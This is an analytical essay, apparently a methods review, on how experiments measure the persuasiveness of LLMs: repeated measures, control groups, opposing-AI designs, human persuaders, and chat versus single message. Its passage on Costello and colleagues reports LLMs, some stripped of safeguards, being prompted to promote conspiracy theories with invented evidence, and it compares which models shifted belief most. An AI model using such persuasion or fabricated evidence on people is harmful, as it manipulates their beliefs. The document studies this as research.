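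Liu and Zhang show that the usual test for a carryover gap is weak, although researchers often rely on it and use both rounds if they find no gap. They took data from an experiment in which people rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". The wording made a difference of 0.28 on a three-point scale. When they altered the data to create a carryover gap of 0.20, enough to bias the estimate by 0.10, the test did not detect it. They advise researchers to explain why the gap should be close to zero and to report how large it would have to be to overturn the result.

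In the 2026 experiments, the LLMs' advantage over human persuaders also held in persuadees' first sessions, so carryover from earlier sessions cannot fully explain it. Persuadees discussed a different issue in each session within a study, which makes it less likely that one conversation changed their opinion on the next issue.

### Does asking twice change the answers?

The gains in precision depend on asking people's opinions before the conversation, which may itself affect the result. Someone who has just reported 30% support for a policy may be reluctant to report 60% a few minutes later, which would make the measured effect too small. The repeated question may also reveal what the study is about and lead some people to give the answer they think the researchers want, which could make the measured effect too large.

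In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) ran six studies comparing designs that measure opinion repeatedly with designs that measure it only at the end. The treatments included a fact about foreign aid, the parties' positions on importing prescription drugs, arguments about genetically modified food, and the "welfare" wording that Liu and Zhang later reanalysed. The repeated-measures designs tended to give the same results and were substantially more precise. Clifford and colleagues recommended repeated measurement, and many researchers have since cited their paper to justify it.

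But their six samples, two of students and four from online panels, were too small to rule out a modest bias. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran a much larger test with 13,163 American adults. They repeated four of the earlier six experiments and added two others. Participants took part in all six and were asked for their opinion only once in two of them, chosen at random. Running the six experiments in three separate samples, one of them from Prolific, gave 18 comparisons between asking once and asking twice.

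Asking twice reduced the estimated effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by an average of 20% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). Jordan and colleagues also found that it cut the standard error by a median of 49%, and they still recommend it for most experiments. In the three Prolific experiments that used the first answer as persuasion studies do, the standard error fell by 43% to 48%. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.82 to 0.85, so the value of 0.8 used in this section is realistic for such participants.

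The evidence is mixed on whether the effects are smaller because people want to appear consistent. If so, putting more questions between the two measurements should make the effects larger, because people would forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues randomly varied the distance between the measurements and found that it made little difference; if anything, effects were slightly smaller when the measurements were further apart. Many people also seemed unaware of what they had first answered. Among those whose answer changed, half said that their opinion had stayed about the same.

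The reduction was 54% among people who correctly reported whether they had changed their answer and 2% among the rest. This would fit the idea that people have to remember their first answer to stick to it. However, the treatment affected who fell into which group, since people who change their answer are more likely to misreport it. The groups are therefore no longer randomised, and Jordan and colleagues treat the pattern as only suggestive.

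They make an exception to their recommendation of asking twice for experiments in which the sample and the effect are both large and the exact effect size matters. Large persuasion experiments fit this description. If the true effect of a conversation were 12.5 points and asking twice reduced it by 20%, the experiment would report 10 points, which is 2.5 points too low, however many people took part. An experiment with 1,000 people per arm that asked only once would typically be off by about 1.3 points.

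Asking twice is still the better choice for comparing models. If it reduced measured effects by 20%, a 1-point gap between models would shrink to 0.8 points. Detecting that smaller gap would take about 7,900 people per arm, compared with 14,100 to detect the full 1-point gap when researchers ask only once. The ranking of the models would also stay the same if the reduction were proportionally similar for all of them.

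The 20% figure may not apply to conversations. The treatments in these experiments were a sentence or two long, or a change in wording, while a chat with an LLM takes several minutes and may give people a reason to change their minds that they are happy to admit to. On the other hand, participants in the UK study also explained their view in writing before the chat, which might commit them to it more firmly than answering on a slider does. Everyone in that study answered the opinion questions both before and after the chat, so its data cannot show how large the reduction was. Researchers could measure it by skipping the first set of questions for a randomly chosen fraction of each arm.

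## Comparison groups: no chat, a neutral chat, an opposing chat or a human persuader

However precisely researchers measure opinion, the size of an effect also depends on what the comparison group did. Suppose that participants start at 50 on average, and that a chat with an LLM arguing for a policy leaves them at 60. The table sets this one chat against six comparisons, using invented averages:

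| What the comparison group does | Its average afterwards | Effect in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison group; researchers report the change from 50 | none | 10 |
| Answers the opinion questions twice | 51 | 9 |
| Chats with an LLM about dogs | 52 | 8 |
| Discusses the policy with an LLM that takes no side | 54 | 6 |
| Talks with an LLM arguing against the policy | 42 | 18 |
| Talks with a human arguing for the policy | 56 | 4 |

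All six figures are correct. But two papers could describe the same conversation and report "18 points" in one and "4 points" in the other, and a reader could easily and mistakenly conclude that the first LLM was far more persuasive.

### No chat, or a chat about something else

If the comparison group only answers the questions again, subtracting its average removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as those due to second thoughts or a careless first answer. The estimate still includes the effects of spending several minutes on the issue, putting views into words, using a chatbot (which some people enjoy) and reading the LLM's arguments. This is the right comparison for a campaign deciding whether to offer voters a chatbot or leave them alone, because the chatbot would combine all of these. It is less useful for finding out how much the arguments contributed.

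An active control also removes most of the effects that chatting with an AI has regardless of topic. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with GPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, so both groups typed messages, waited for replies and dealt with an AI.

When the control group has a neutral chat, the estimated effect includes any change that comes from thinking about the issue. The treatment group has just spent a quarter of an hour on a government policy, and the control group has not. People who think hard about a question sometimes change their minds without hearing any new argument.

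There is some evidence that simply chatting with an AI has little effect on belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) left out a control arm in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* because earlier experiments with their method had found essentially no change in belief among people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. If that holds generally, a no-chat control and a neutral-chat control should give similar results.

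### Two AIs on opposite sides

Some researchers have no control group and instead compare two persuaders who argue for opposite sides. Suppose that both groups would have ended at an average of m without any persuasion, that one LLM raises its group's average by a, and that the other lowers its group's average by b. Then:

gap = (m + a) − (m − b) = a + b

If a and b are both 5, the gap is 10 points, twice what either LLM achieved.

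Because m drops out, the gap excludes everything the two arms have in common, including the time spent thinking about the issue. This design also needs fewer people, since by the formula in the previous section, detecting a 10-point gap takes a quarter as many participants per arm as detecting a 5-point effect. However, researchers cannot work out a and b separately from the gap. A gap of 10 could come from 5 and 5, from 9 and 1, or from 12 and −2, in which case the second LLM has moved people away from the side it argued for.

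The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025). In one, 2,306 Americans rated their preference before the 2024 US presidential election on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained their views on it. Then they exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported one of the two candidates. The AI had their answers and could search the internet for facts.

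Afterwards, people who had talked with the pro-Trump AI were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked with the pro-Harris AI (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7), after adjustment for their first answers. No group had a neutral chat, so the 2.9 points is the gap between two groups that the AIs pushed in opposite directions. If both AIs were equally effective, each moved people by about 1.4 points.

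Readers can easily mistake the 2.9-point gap, which is the combined effect of two opposing AIs, for the effect of one. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, write that conversations favouring one candidate increased support for that candidate by around 2–3 points. A referee's report in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, as the manuscript was then called, also discusses a shift of 2–3 points. If Vargiu and Nai and the referee were referring to the 2.9-point gap, they attributed the combined effect to each AI. Vargiu and Nai also compare the effect with that of political advertising, which would be fair only if the advertising figure were also a gap between two opposing advertisements.

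For the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues reported both the gap between groups that talked to opposing AIs and each group's change from its own first answers. In Canada, with 1,530 participants, the gap between an AI supporting Mark Carney and one supporting Pierre Poilievre was 10.0 points. The pro-Carney AI moved its group by 4.6 points and the pro-Poilievre AI by 5.2. In Poland, with 2,118 participants, the gap between AIs supporting Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki was 9.9 points, and each moved its group by 5.2. The two changes add up to 9.7 points in Canada and 10.4 in Poland. These sums differ slightly from the gaps because the gaps come from a regression that adjusts for small differences in where the groups started.

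The three gaps are comparable with one another, so it is fair to conclude that the AIs moved Canadians and Poles about three times as far as Americans. The 9.4 points in the UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the effect of arguing for one side, so its closest equivalents are the one-sided changes of about 5 points, not the gaps.

The gaps of 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland also cover only the participants whose AI had the standard instruction, 766 Canadians and 523 Poles. Lin and colleagues randomly gave the other AIs a different instruction, such as to argue without facts or evidence. When the AI was told to argue without facts, the gap fell to about 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland.

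Comparing two opposing chats doubles the differences between instructions as well as the effects themselves. Banning facts narrowed the Canadian gap by 5.9 points, but it reduced each AI's own effect by only about 2.6. The small Polish gap combines two unequal effects. Without facts, the pro-Trzaskowski AI still moved people by 1.9 points, while the pro-Nawrocki AI moved them by 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The pro-Nawrocki AI backfired among Nawrocki's own supporters, who ended up 3.3 points closer to Trzaskowski.

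Halving a gap is only a rule of thumb, because it assumes that both AIs have equally large effects. Lin and colleagues also asked Americans how likely they were to vote. Among Trump supporters, the gap between the two arms was 2.2 points on a 0–100 scale. The pro-Trump AI had raised their likelihood of voting by 2.6 points from their first answer, so the pro-Harris AI contributed almost nothing to the gap. Halving the gap would have understated the pro-Trump AI's effect.

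Lin and colleagues mixed the two designs in a smaller experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. They divided 501 people by their initial support and gave each group a different comparison:

| Initial support (0–100) | Comparison | Difference in final support |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | AI arguing for a yes vote, against a control AI | 14.8 points |
| 20 to 80 | AI arguing for a yes vote, against an AI arguing for a no vote | 22.7 points |
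| Above 80 | AI arguing for a no vote, against a control AI | 5.6 points |

The data are too imprecise to show whether people in the middle or strong opponents were easier to persuade. The 22.7 points for people in the middle is a gap between opposing AIs, and half of it, 11.4 points, is smaller than the effect on strong opponents. But only 99 strong opponents took part, and the confidence interval for the effect on them runs from 6.0 to 23.7 points.

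The control AI was particularly important for the two outer groups, because regression to the mean would move both in the direction the persuading AI was arguing for. Without a control, that movement would have counted as persuasion.

Accounts differ on what participants in these experiments knew. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the supplement, however, Lin and colleagues told the American participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. They disclosed in the debriefing that the AI had been instructed to persuade. Both arms received the same introduction, so it cannot by itself have caused a difference between them, but people who believe an AI is neutral may give its arguments more weight.

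### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues also used opposing AIs but report their results differently. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true on a 0–100 scale. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The software randomly assigned them to an LLM that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the four experiments, the prompt allowed the LLM to invent evidence.

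The main figures are changes from people's own first answers. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the LLM argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Each figure covers one side, as a comparison with a neutral chat would, but no control group's change has been subtracted. The last column of the table adds the sizes of the two changes to show what the gap between opposing AIs would have been.

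| Persuader | Rise when arguing for | Fall when arguing against | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 25.7 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 41.4 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 39.4 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Costello and colleagues report the "swing", which is the rise in belief in one arm plus the fall in the other. The swing was largest for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, at 38.7 points. Because this figure is a sum, comparing it with the 13.6 points from the first experiment doesn't show that the 9/11 theory was almost three times as easy to promote as the average one.

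The lack of a control group matters most for the paper's central question, which is whether it is easier to talk people out of a conspiracy theory than into one. Suppose everyone's belief would have risen by 1 point even without the LLM's arguments, perhaps because writing about a theory makes it seem more plausible. The measured effect would then be 1 point too large for promoting the theory and 1 point too small for debunking it. The true effects in the first experiment would be 12.6 points for promoting and 13.1 for debunking, which reverses their order. Costello and colleagues found no significant difference between the two directions, but an unmeasured drift of a point or two either way could hide or create a small difference.

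Drift cannot explain the larger contrasts. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, debunking worked 6.4 points better than promoting, and beliefs would have to drift downwards by over 3 points to produce that gap. Drift also doesn't affect comparisons between models arguing in the same direction, because it is the same for all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 was about 7 points more effective than Gemini 3 Pro at promoting conspiracy theories, and adding a control group would not change that difference.

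A comparison of opposing AIs can also mislead when a model doesn't argue the side it was assigned. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue for a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in 15.6%. Belief in that arm fell by 14.0 points. Belief also fell in the arm where GPT-5.2 was told to argue against the theory, so the difference between the two arms would have hidden most of the model's effect on people. Comparing randomly assigned arms measures the effect of the instruction, which may differ from the effect of the argument the researchers intended.

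The same problem affects the "only accurate claims" row of the table. The LLM failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those. Belief must have risen by just under 8 points in the rest to produce the overall rise of 4.6 points. The 4.6-point figure is more informative about the effect of the instruction, and the 8-point figure about the effect of truthful arguments for a false conclusion. The 8-point figure is less secure, because people in the conversations where the LLM complied may have chosen different theories from people in the others.

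### Is a chat without persuasive instructions neutral?

A chat about the same issue with an LLM that takes no side can also control for the effect of thinking about the issue, but only if the LLM has no influence of its own. *The AI's Poker Face*, published in October 2026, describes a test of this condition with 616 people in the UK. Three groups had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about feminism. In one group it maintained that feminism has not gone far enough, in another that it has gone too far, and in the third it had no assigned position. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views without any AI.

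The researchers did not tell GPT-4o to persuade anyone, even in the groups where it had a position, but opinions moved in all three AI groups. Compared with the control group, the "not far enough" AI moved people 9.6 points towards its position and the "too far" AI moved them 3.8 points towards its own, on a 0–100 scale converted from the study's 0–10 scale. The AI without a position moved people about as much as the "too far" AI did, shifting them 3.7 points towards "not far enough" (95% confidence interval roughly 1.0 to 6.4).

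The researchers explain this by GPT-4o's lean towards feminism, which they say shows even when nobody gives it a side. Their coding of the conversations makes this plausible, since in 73% of its conversations the AI without a position introduced facts or examples that the participant had not mentioned. But they also note that good arguments for "too far" may be scarcer, and that social pressure favours feminist answers. Some of the 3.7 points might also come from thinking about feminism for longer, with or without an AI, because the control group recorded only a brief statement while the conversations lasted more than ten minutes on average.

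The choice of comparison changes the result considerably:

| Comparison | "Not far enough" AI | "Too far" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded statement, no AI | 9.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Chat with an AI that has no position | 5.9 points | 7.5 points |
| Half the gap between the two opposing AIs | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |

Measured against a recorded statement, the feminist AI looks two and a half times as persuasive as its opponent. Measured against the AI that had no position, it looks slightly less persuasive than its opponent, though the 1.6-point difference is well within the margin of error. The first row shows the total effect of talking with each AI. The second shows how much giving the AI a position adds to the effect of talking with an AI that has none, and by that measure the two positions were about equally effective.

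Using a chat on the topic as the comparison removes the effect of attention from the estimate, but the chat is not a placebo, because it may also remove some persuasion or add some, depending on the slant of the model's answers on that issue. The voice study used only one model and one topic, so we can't tell from it how common this is. A neutral chat about something unrelated avoids the problem but leaves the effect of attention in the estimate. An experiment could include both comparison groups and report both differences.

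### Human persuaders

Comparing an LLM with a human persuader measures how much more or less persuasive the LLM is than a person would be in its place. The result depends on who that person is, how hard they try, and whether the rules of the chat suit them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) designed four experiments to give the humans a good chance. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. The first three were about opinions on UK policies, and the last was about donations to charity.

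Human persuaders had to be online when persuadees arrived, so the researchers opened the experiments for four hours at a time and had the persuaders log in while the LLMs were running. The software randomly assigned each arriving persuadee to an LLM, a human persuader or the neutral chat. Persuadees assigned to a human had to wait until one was free, and some never got a partner. This could have made the groups different, for example by leaving only patient people in the human arm, but the researchers report that neither the failed matches nor the longer waits changed the LLMs' advantage.

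The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was human. They also did not ask them to guess, because most people took part several times and the question might have affected later conversations. Many persuadees could presumably still tell, since the LLMs' replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, so recognising an LLM may not matter much, but the experiments do not test this directly.

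The human persuaders came from four groups. The 132 random laypeople were ordinary Prolific workers. The 87 selected laypeople were among the best performers in a four-round tournament in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

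| Human persuaders | Preparation | Pay and rewards | Effect compared with a neutral chat | LLMs' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | £12 an hour; £10 for the top 10% | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | Tournament; 4 days' notice | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 21 days' notice; about 8 paid hours of research; practice conversations | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
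| Canvassers | 7 days' notice | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for. The bonus per conversation was £15 multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to the LLMs, so a debater who matched the LLMs would have earned £15 per conversation. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to explain the humans' results. The LLMs also had an advantage, since they were prompted to concentrate on information, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study.

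The table compares every group of humans with the same benchmark, the average effect of the LLMs over all three opinion experiments. The last two columns therefore add up to 12.8 or 12.9 points in every row. (The 13.9 points in the previous section is the average for the first two experiments.) The debaters in the table took part only in the first experiment. They were 4.6 points behind the benchmark, but 6.0 points behind the LLMs in that experiment. The 6.0 is the better estimate of how debaters compare with LLMs under the same conditions, because persuadees in that experiment were randomly assigned to a debater or an LLM. The 4.6 also reflects LLM conversations that took place months later, partly with other models.

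For the same reason, the table is weak evidence that debaters persuade better than canvassers. The two groups took part in different experiments and tried to persuade different people, and the confidence intervals for their effects overlap (6.8 to 9.7 for debaters and 5.4 to 8.5 for canvassers).

The neutral chat does not affect the difference between LLMs and humans, because the same control average is subtracted from both. It is needed to show that the humans persuaded anyone at all, and it affects the ratio of the two effects. The LLMs' effect was 2.7 times that of random laypeople (12.9 against 4.7 points). If the neutral chat had itself made people 2 points more favourable to the policies, the effects compared with no chat would be 14.9 and 6.7 points. The difference would still be 8.2 points, but the ratio would fall to 2.2.

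The neutral chat is also a slightly worse control for the human persuaders than for the LLMs, because the partner in it was always an AI. A person making small talk would have been a closer match for the human arms.

LLMs and human persuaders differ in more than the quality of their arguments. The LLMs wrote over five times as much per message and hardly paused. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and humans could not start typing until their partner had replied. Outside the experiment, a canvasser working by text could paste in prepared answers. Professional canvassers may also depend on voice and physical presence, which a text chat removes. The LLMs out-persuaded these people in typed conversations between strangers, but the result could be different in door-to-door canvassing.

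### Why earlier comparisons found rough parity

A December 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found an average difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans of about 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The LLMs' 8.2-point advantage over random laypeople is much larger, at about 0.27 standard deviations if opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points. This discrepancy needs an explanation.

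The choice of control group cannot explain why Hackenburg and colleagues' results differ from those of earlier conversation experiments, because it cancels out when researchers compare an LLM with a human. The skill of the human persuaders doesn't explain the difference either. LLMs have a smaller advantage over better persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues found the largest advantage over ordinary crowd-workers, who most resemble the human persuaders in the earlier experiments.

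Differences in the LLMs and the format are more promising explanations. Most of the comparisons in the meta-analysis used single messages, and most of those used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The 2026 experiments used much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Single messages also remove one of an LLM's main advantages, its speed, because a person can take as long as they like to write one. In a live chat, the person has to think and type while someone waits. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an LLM to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

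The earlier conversation experiments differ from the 2026 ones in other ways. In Salvi and colleagues' 2025 trial of GPT-4, participants debated in a fixed sequence of opening, rebuttal and conclusion. GPT-4 had a clear advantage over human opponents only when it had personal information about the participant. The fixed stages limited how much either side could say, which would reduce the benefit of writing quickly.

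In an experiment first released in 2025, Schoenegger and colleagues had persuaders steer people towards a right or wrong answer in a quiz where people earned money for correct answers. They measured the share of people who gave the answer the persuader wanted. An LLM could beat human persuaders who stood to earn a bonus, which agrees in direction with the later result. Hackenburg and colleagues copied their payment scheme for the random laypeople, which makes the incentives comparable. But changing someone's answer to a factual question is a different task from changing their view of a government policy, so the sizes of the two effects cannot be compared directly.

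Studies with opposite results can also average out to near zero. Because the meta-analysis combined such different studies, adding a few more conversation experiments with recent models would change its average. To find out how much of the later advantage comes from better models, researchers would have to test an old model such as GPT-3.5 in the 2026 set-up, with the same prompt and the same human persuaders.

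## Live conversation against a single written message

To measure how much conversation adds, researchers need an arm in which the same LLM writes a single persuasive message. The 2025 UK study included one in Study 1, where GPT-4o wrote a message of about 200 words, and another in Study 3, where GPT-4.5 did the same.

| | Study 1 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
| Policy statements | 10 | 697 |
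| People who read a message | 1,503 | 926 |
| People who chatted with the same model | 6,686 | 2,625 |
| Effect of the message, in scale points | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Additional effect of the chat (95% confidence interval) | 2.94 (1.45 to 4.43) | 3.60 (2.55 to 4.65) |

The chat was more persuasive than the message with both models. Its average advantage, with more weight on the more precise result, was about 3.4 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 4.2. The message still had roughly two-thirds of the chat's effect, although reading 200 words takes only about a minute and the average persuasive chat lasted nine minutes.

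### Which chats belong in the comparison

Hackenburg and colleagues compared each message only with chats by the model that wrote it. GPT-4o wrote the message in Study 1, so they left the other 12 models out of that comparison. The average persuasive chat across all 13 models had an effect of about 7.2 points, which would have given conversation an advantage of only about 1 point over GPT-4o's message. Six of the smaller models were less persuasive in a conversation than GPT-4o was in one message.

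In Study 3 the researchers also left out the half of the GPT-4.5 chats in which the reward model picked the replies. GPT-4.5 had written the static messages without this help. Chats with the reward model had an effect of 11.8 points, against 10.5 without it, so including them would have raised the apparent advantage of conversation from 3.6 to about 4.2 points, with the extra 0.6 points coming from the reward model.

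The arms still differed in their prompts. The LLM in each chat received either a basic prompt or one of seven that described a persuasion strategy, while the LLM that wrote the static messages received no strategy. This probably had little effect on the average result, because the effects of the good and bad strategies nearly cancelled out. Across all the models in Study 1, the average chat was about 0.3 points more persuasive than a chat with the basic prompt. In Study 3 it was about 0.1 points less persuasive.

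The difference in prompts matters more when comparing the best chat with the best message. Telling the LLM to focus on facts and evidence made Study 3 chats 2.8 points more persuasive than the basic prompt did. The same instruction might also have improved the messages, but neither static arm used it.

### How firm the 3-point advantage is

The advantage appeared with two models and two sets of issues, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model or one set of issues. The percentages in the paper are less reliable than the differences in points. Hackenburg and colleagues report that chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading its message, but the 2.94-point difference divided by the message's 6.1-point effect is 48%. To get 41%, the message effect would have to be about 7.2 points. The 52% they report for GPT-4.5 matches the other figures.

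The confidence interval in Study 1 is also surprisingly wide. It is about 40% wider than the one in Study 3, even though the comparison included more than twice as many people. An analysis that did not adjust for people's pre-treatment opinions would produce an interval of about that width. If that is the reason, adjusting for them would make the Study 1 estimate considerably more precise.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that larger models may improve conversations more than they improve static messages. The static arms provide little evidence on this. The advantage of chatting was 0.66 points larger with GPT-4.5 than with GPT-4o, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points, and the two studies used different issues.

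The advantage may also be short-lived. A month after Study 1, the effect was 3.2 points among people who had chatted with GPT-4o and 3.0 among those who had read its message. The gap had shrunk by 2.84 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 5.21), almost to zero. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a remaining advantage of a point or two, but they provide no evidence that a conversation has a much larger lasting effect than a message.

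### Does a smaller study contradict this result?

Hackenburg and colleagues write that their finding contrasts sharply with that of a smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025). But a small study that finds no clear advantage for conversation does not necessarily contradict a large one that finds a 3-point advantage. By the sample-size formula used earlier, an experiment needs about 560 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap.

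Suppose a study has 200 people in each arm and finds no difference in persuasiveness between the chat and the message. With the same assumptions about the spread and stability of answers, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to 3.5. The study has not detected an advantage, but it cannot rule out one of 3 points. With 2,000 people per arm, the interval would run from about −1.1 to 1.1, and the two results would conflict.

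Comparing two studies' estimates directly is a better way to judge whether they disagree than noting that only one was statistically significant. The standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the invented small study and the combined UK estimate, it is √(1.8² + 0.44²) ≈ 1.85 points. The estimates differ by 3.4 points, or 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold of about 2.

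Experiments comparing a "conversation" with a "static message" could get clearly different results because those terms cover a range of treatments. The advantage of a chat depends on how long it lasts and how good the message is. An experiment with a brief chat and a long, carefully written message could find no difference, while one with a nine-minute chat and a 200-word message finds a 3-point advantage for the chat. Both could be correct about the treatments they compared.

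Combining more studies does not solve this problem if each study used only one format. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether format explained why LLMs did better against human persuaders in some experiments than in others, and found no significant difference between single messages and conversations. But they measured the LLM's advantage over a human who used the same format, which would not change if conversation made LLMs and humans more persuasive by the same amount.

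They also found that format, model and topic together explained 82% of the variation between studies. But their data contained only 12 estimates, and a statistical model with a separate coefficient for each category of those three features would have about six coefficients. Such a model could fit the 12 estimates well even if format made no difference.

### What else differs between a chat and a message

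Random assignment shows that the chats in the UK study caused more opinion change than the messages did. It does not show which part of the chat was responsible, because the two treatments differed in at least five ways:

- *Time.* People spent several more minutes on the issue.
- *Length.* They had more text to read. The LLMs in the 2026 experiments wrote about 1,900 words per chat (roughly 6.5 messages of 294 words), which is more than nine times the length of a static message.
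- *Number of claims.* More text has room for more facts and arguments.
- *Tailoring to replies.* The LLM could answer an objection that the participant had just raised.
- *Answering.* Participants had to put their own thoughts into words, which may make them think harder about the issue or commit them to a concession.

Conversation could be about 50% more persuasive because of its length as well as tailoring and answering, the two features that only an exchange can have. A 2,000-word essay would also take more time and contain more claims than a 200-word message. If length accounts for the whole 3-point difference, a campaign could get the same result by sending people the essay, provided they read it.

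In both arms, participants explained their initial view in writing before the treatment, so the advantage of the chat comes from any writing they did after that. Half of the LLMs in each arm had information about the participant, including that explanation. Many of the static messages were therefore written for individual participants. For instance, GPT-4o could write one for a person who opposed a policy because of its cost.

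### Personalisation as a test of tailoring

In the UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested one kind of tailoring, personalisation, by randomising whether the LLM received personal information. The average effect was only 0.43 points. This was the average of 11 estimates, for different rounds of chats and kinds of model, which ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 points. Only four were clearly distinguishable from zero.

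The 0.43-point difference measures how much it helps the LLM to have personal information from the start, so tailoring may contribute more than that to the advantage of conversation. An LLM without the information can still read what the participant types. After two or three messages it may know the person's main objection, which is also the most useful thing in the written explanation. The difference would therefore be small even if responding to the participant were very important, so long as the LLM could learn enough during the chat.

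Personalised static messages provide a better test, because their readers cannot tell the LLM anything. The UK study has the necessary data, but Hackenburg and colleagues analysed personalisation only in conversations. In Study 1, 749 people read a personalised message and 754 read a generic one. In Study 3, 453 read a personalised message and 473 a generic one. With the assumptions used earlier, combining the two comparisons would give a standard error of about 0.7 points, small enough to detect an effect of about 2 points but not one of 0.4.

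The deep-canvassing prompt told the LLM to draw out the participant's views before arguing. Averaged over all rounds of chats, it was 1.5 points less persuasive than the basic prompt, which hints that knowing those views is not the main source of a chat's advantage. However, an LLM that spends its first messages asking questions has fewer left for arguments. In Study 3, it made 2.4 fact-checkable claims per chat with the deep-canvassing prompt and 4.3 with the basic one. Better tailoring may have helped, but less than the loss of arguments hurt.

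### Comparison arms that would separate these features

Researchers could separate the features by adding arms that have some of them but not others. In the table below, each arm adds one thing to the arm above it. The effects are invented.

| Arm | Words from the LLM | Participant writes replies | LLM responds to the replies | Effect in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short message | 200 | No | No | 7.0 |
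| Long message | 1,900 | No | No | 8.5 |
| Scripted chat | 1,900 | Yes | No | 9.0 |
| Live chat | 1,900 | Yes | Yes | 10.4 |

In this example, the live chat's effect is 3.4 points larger than the short message's. Of that difference, 1.5 points come from the chat's greater length, including the added reading time and claims, 0.5 from participants writing replies, and 1.4 from the LLM's responses.

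The long message should match the live chats in the number of claims as well as words, since an essay that repeats one argument for 1,900 words would be a poor comparison. People may also skim a long text, whereas they receive a chat in parts. Showing the essay one paragraph at a time could reduce this difference.

The scripted chat is harder to get right. The participant types replies, but the software shows prewritten messages regardless of what they say. If a participant asks about energy bills and gets a paragraph about flooding, they may become annoyed or realise that the messages are scripted. The scripted arm would then do worse than a good persuader who didn't tailor the arguments, and the comparison would exaggerate the value of responding to what participants say.

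Another option is to have participants read the transcript of somebody else's conversation. The LLM's answers make sense because the transcript includes the questions they respond to, and the words and claims are exactly those of a real chat. But the reader doesn't write anything, and the arguments address another person's doubts. Researchers could also vary how well the transcript fits the reader. One group might read the conversation of someone who started with a similar opinion and similar reasons, while another reads a randomly chosen conversation on the same issue. A difference between these groups would show that tailoring matters even when the reader doesn't take part in the conversation.

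Researchers can also limit the total length of the chat to match a short message. For example, they could compare four LLM messages of 50 words each with a single 200-word message. This holds the amount of text constant and measures what the exchange adds. The result may differ from the one for the long versions. Responding to the participant could add 1.4 points when the LLM has space to answer each objection fully, and much less when each reply is limited to 50 words. In that case, the effect of tailoring depends on the length of the chat, and researchers should report the two together.

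Such an experiment would need about 20,400 people across the four arms in the table to detect a difference of about one point, which may be all that each feature contributes. That is slightly more people than took part in Study 3.

### An LLM limited to human speed and length

In the second of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues varied some of these features at once by randomly assigning some persuadees to a constrained LLM, which had to write about as much as a human debater and take about as long. The experiment was designed to compare LLMs with human debaters and did not compare chats with static messages.

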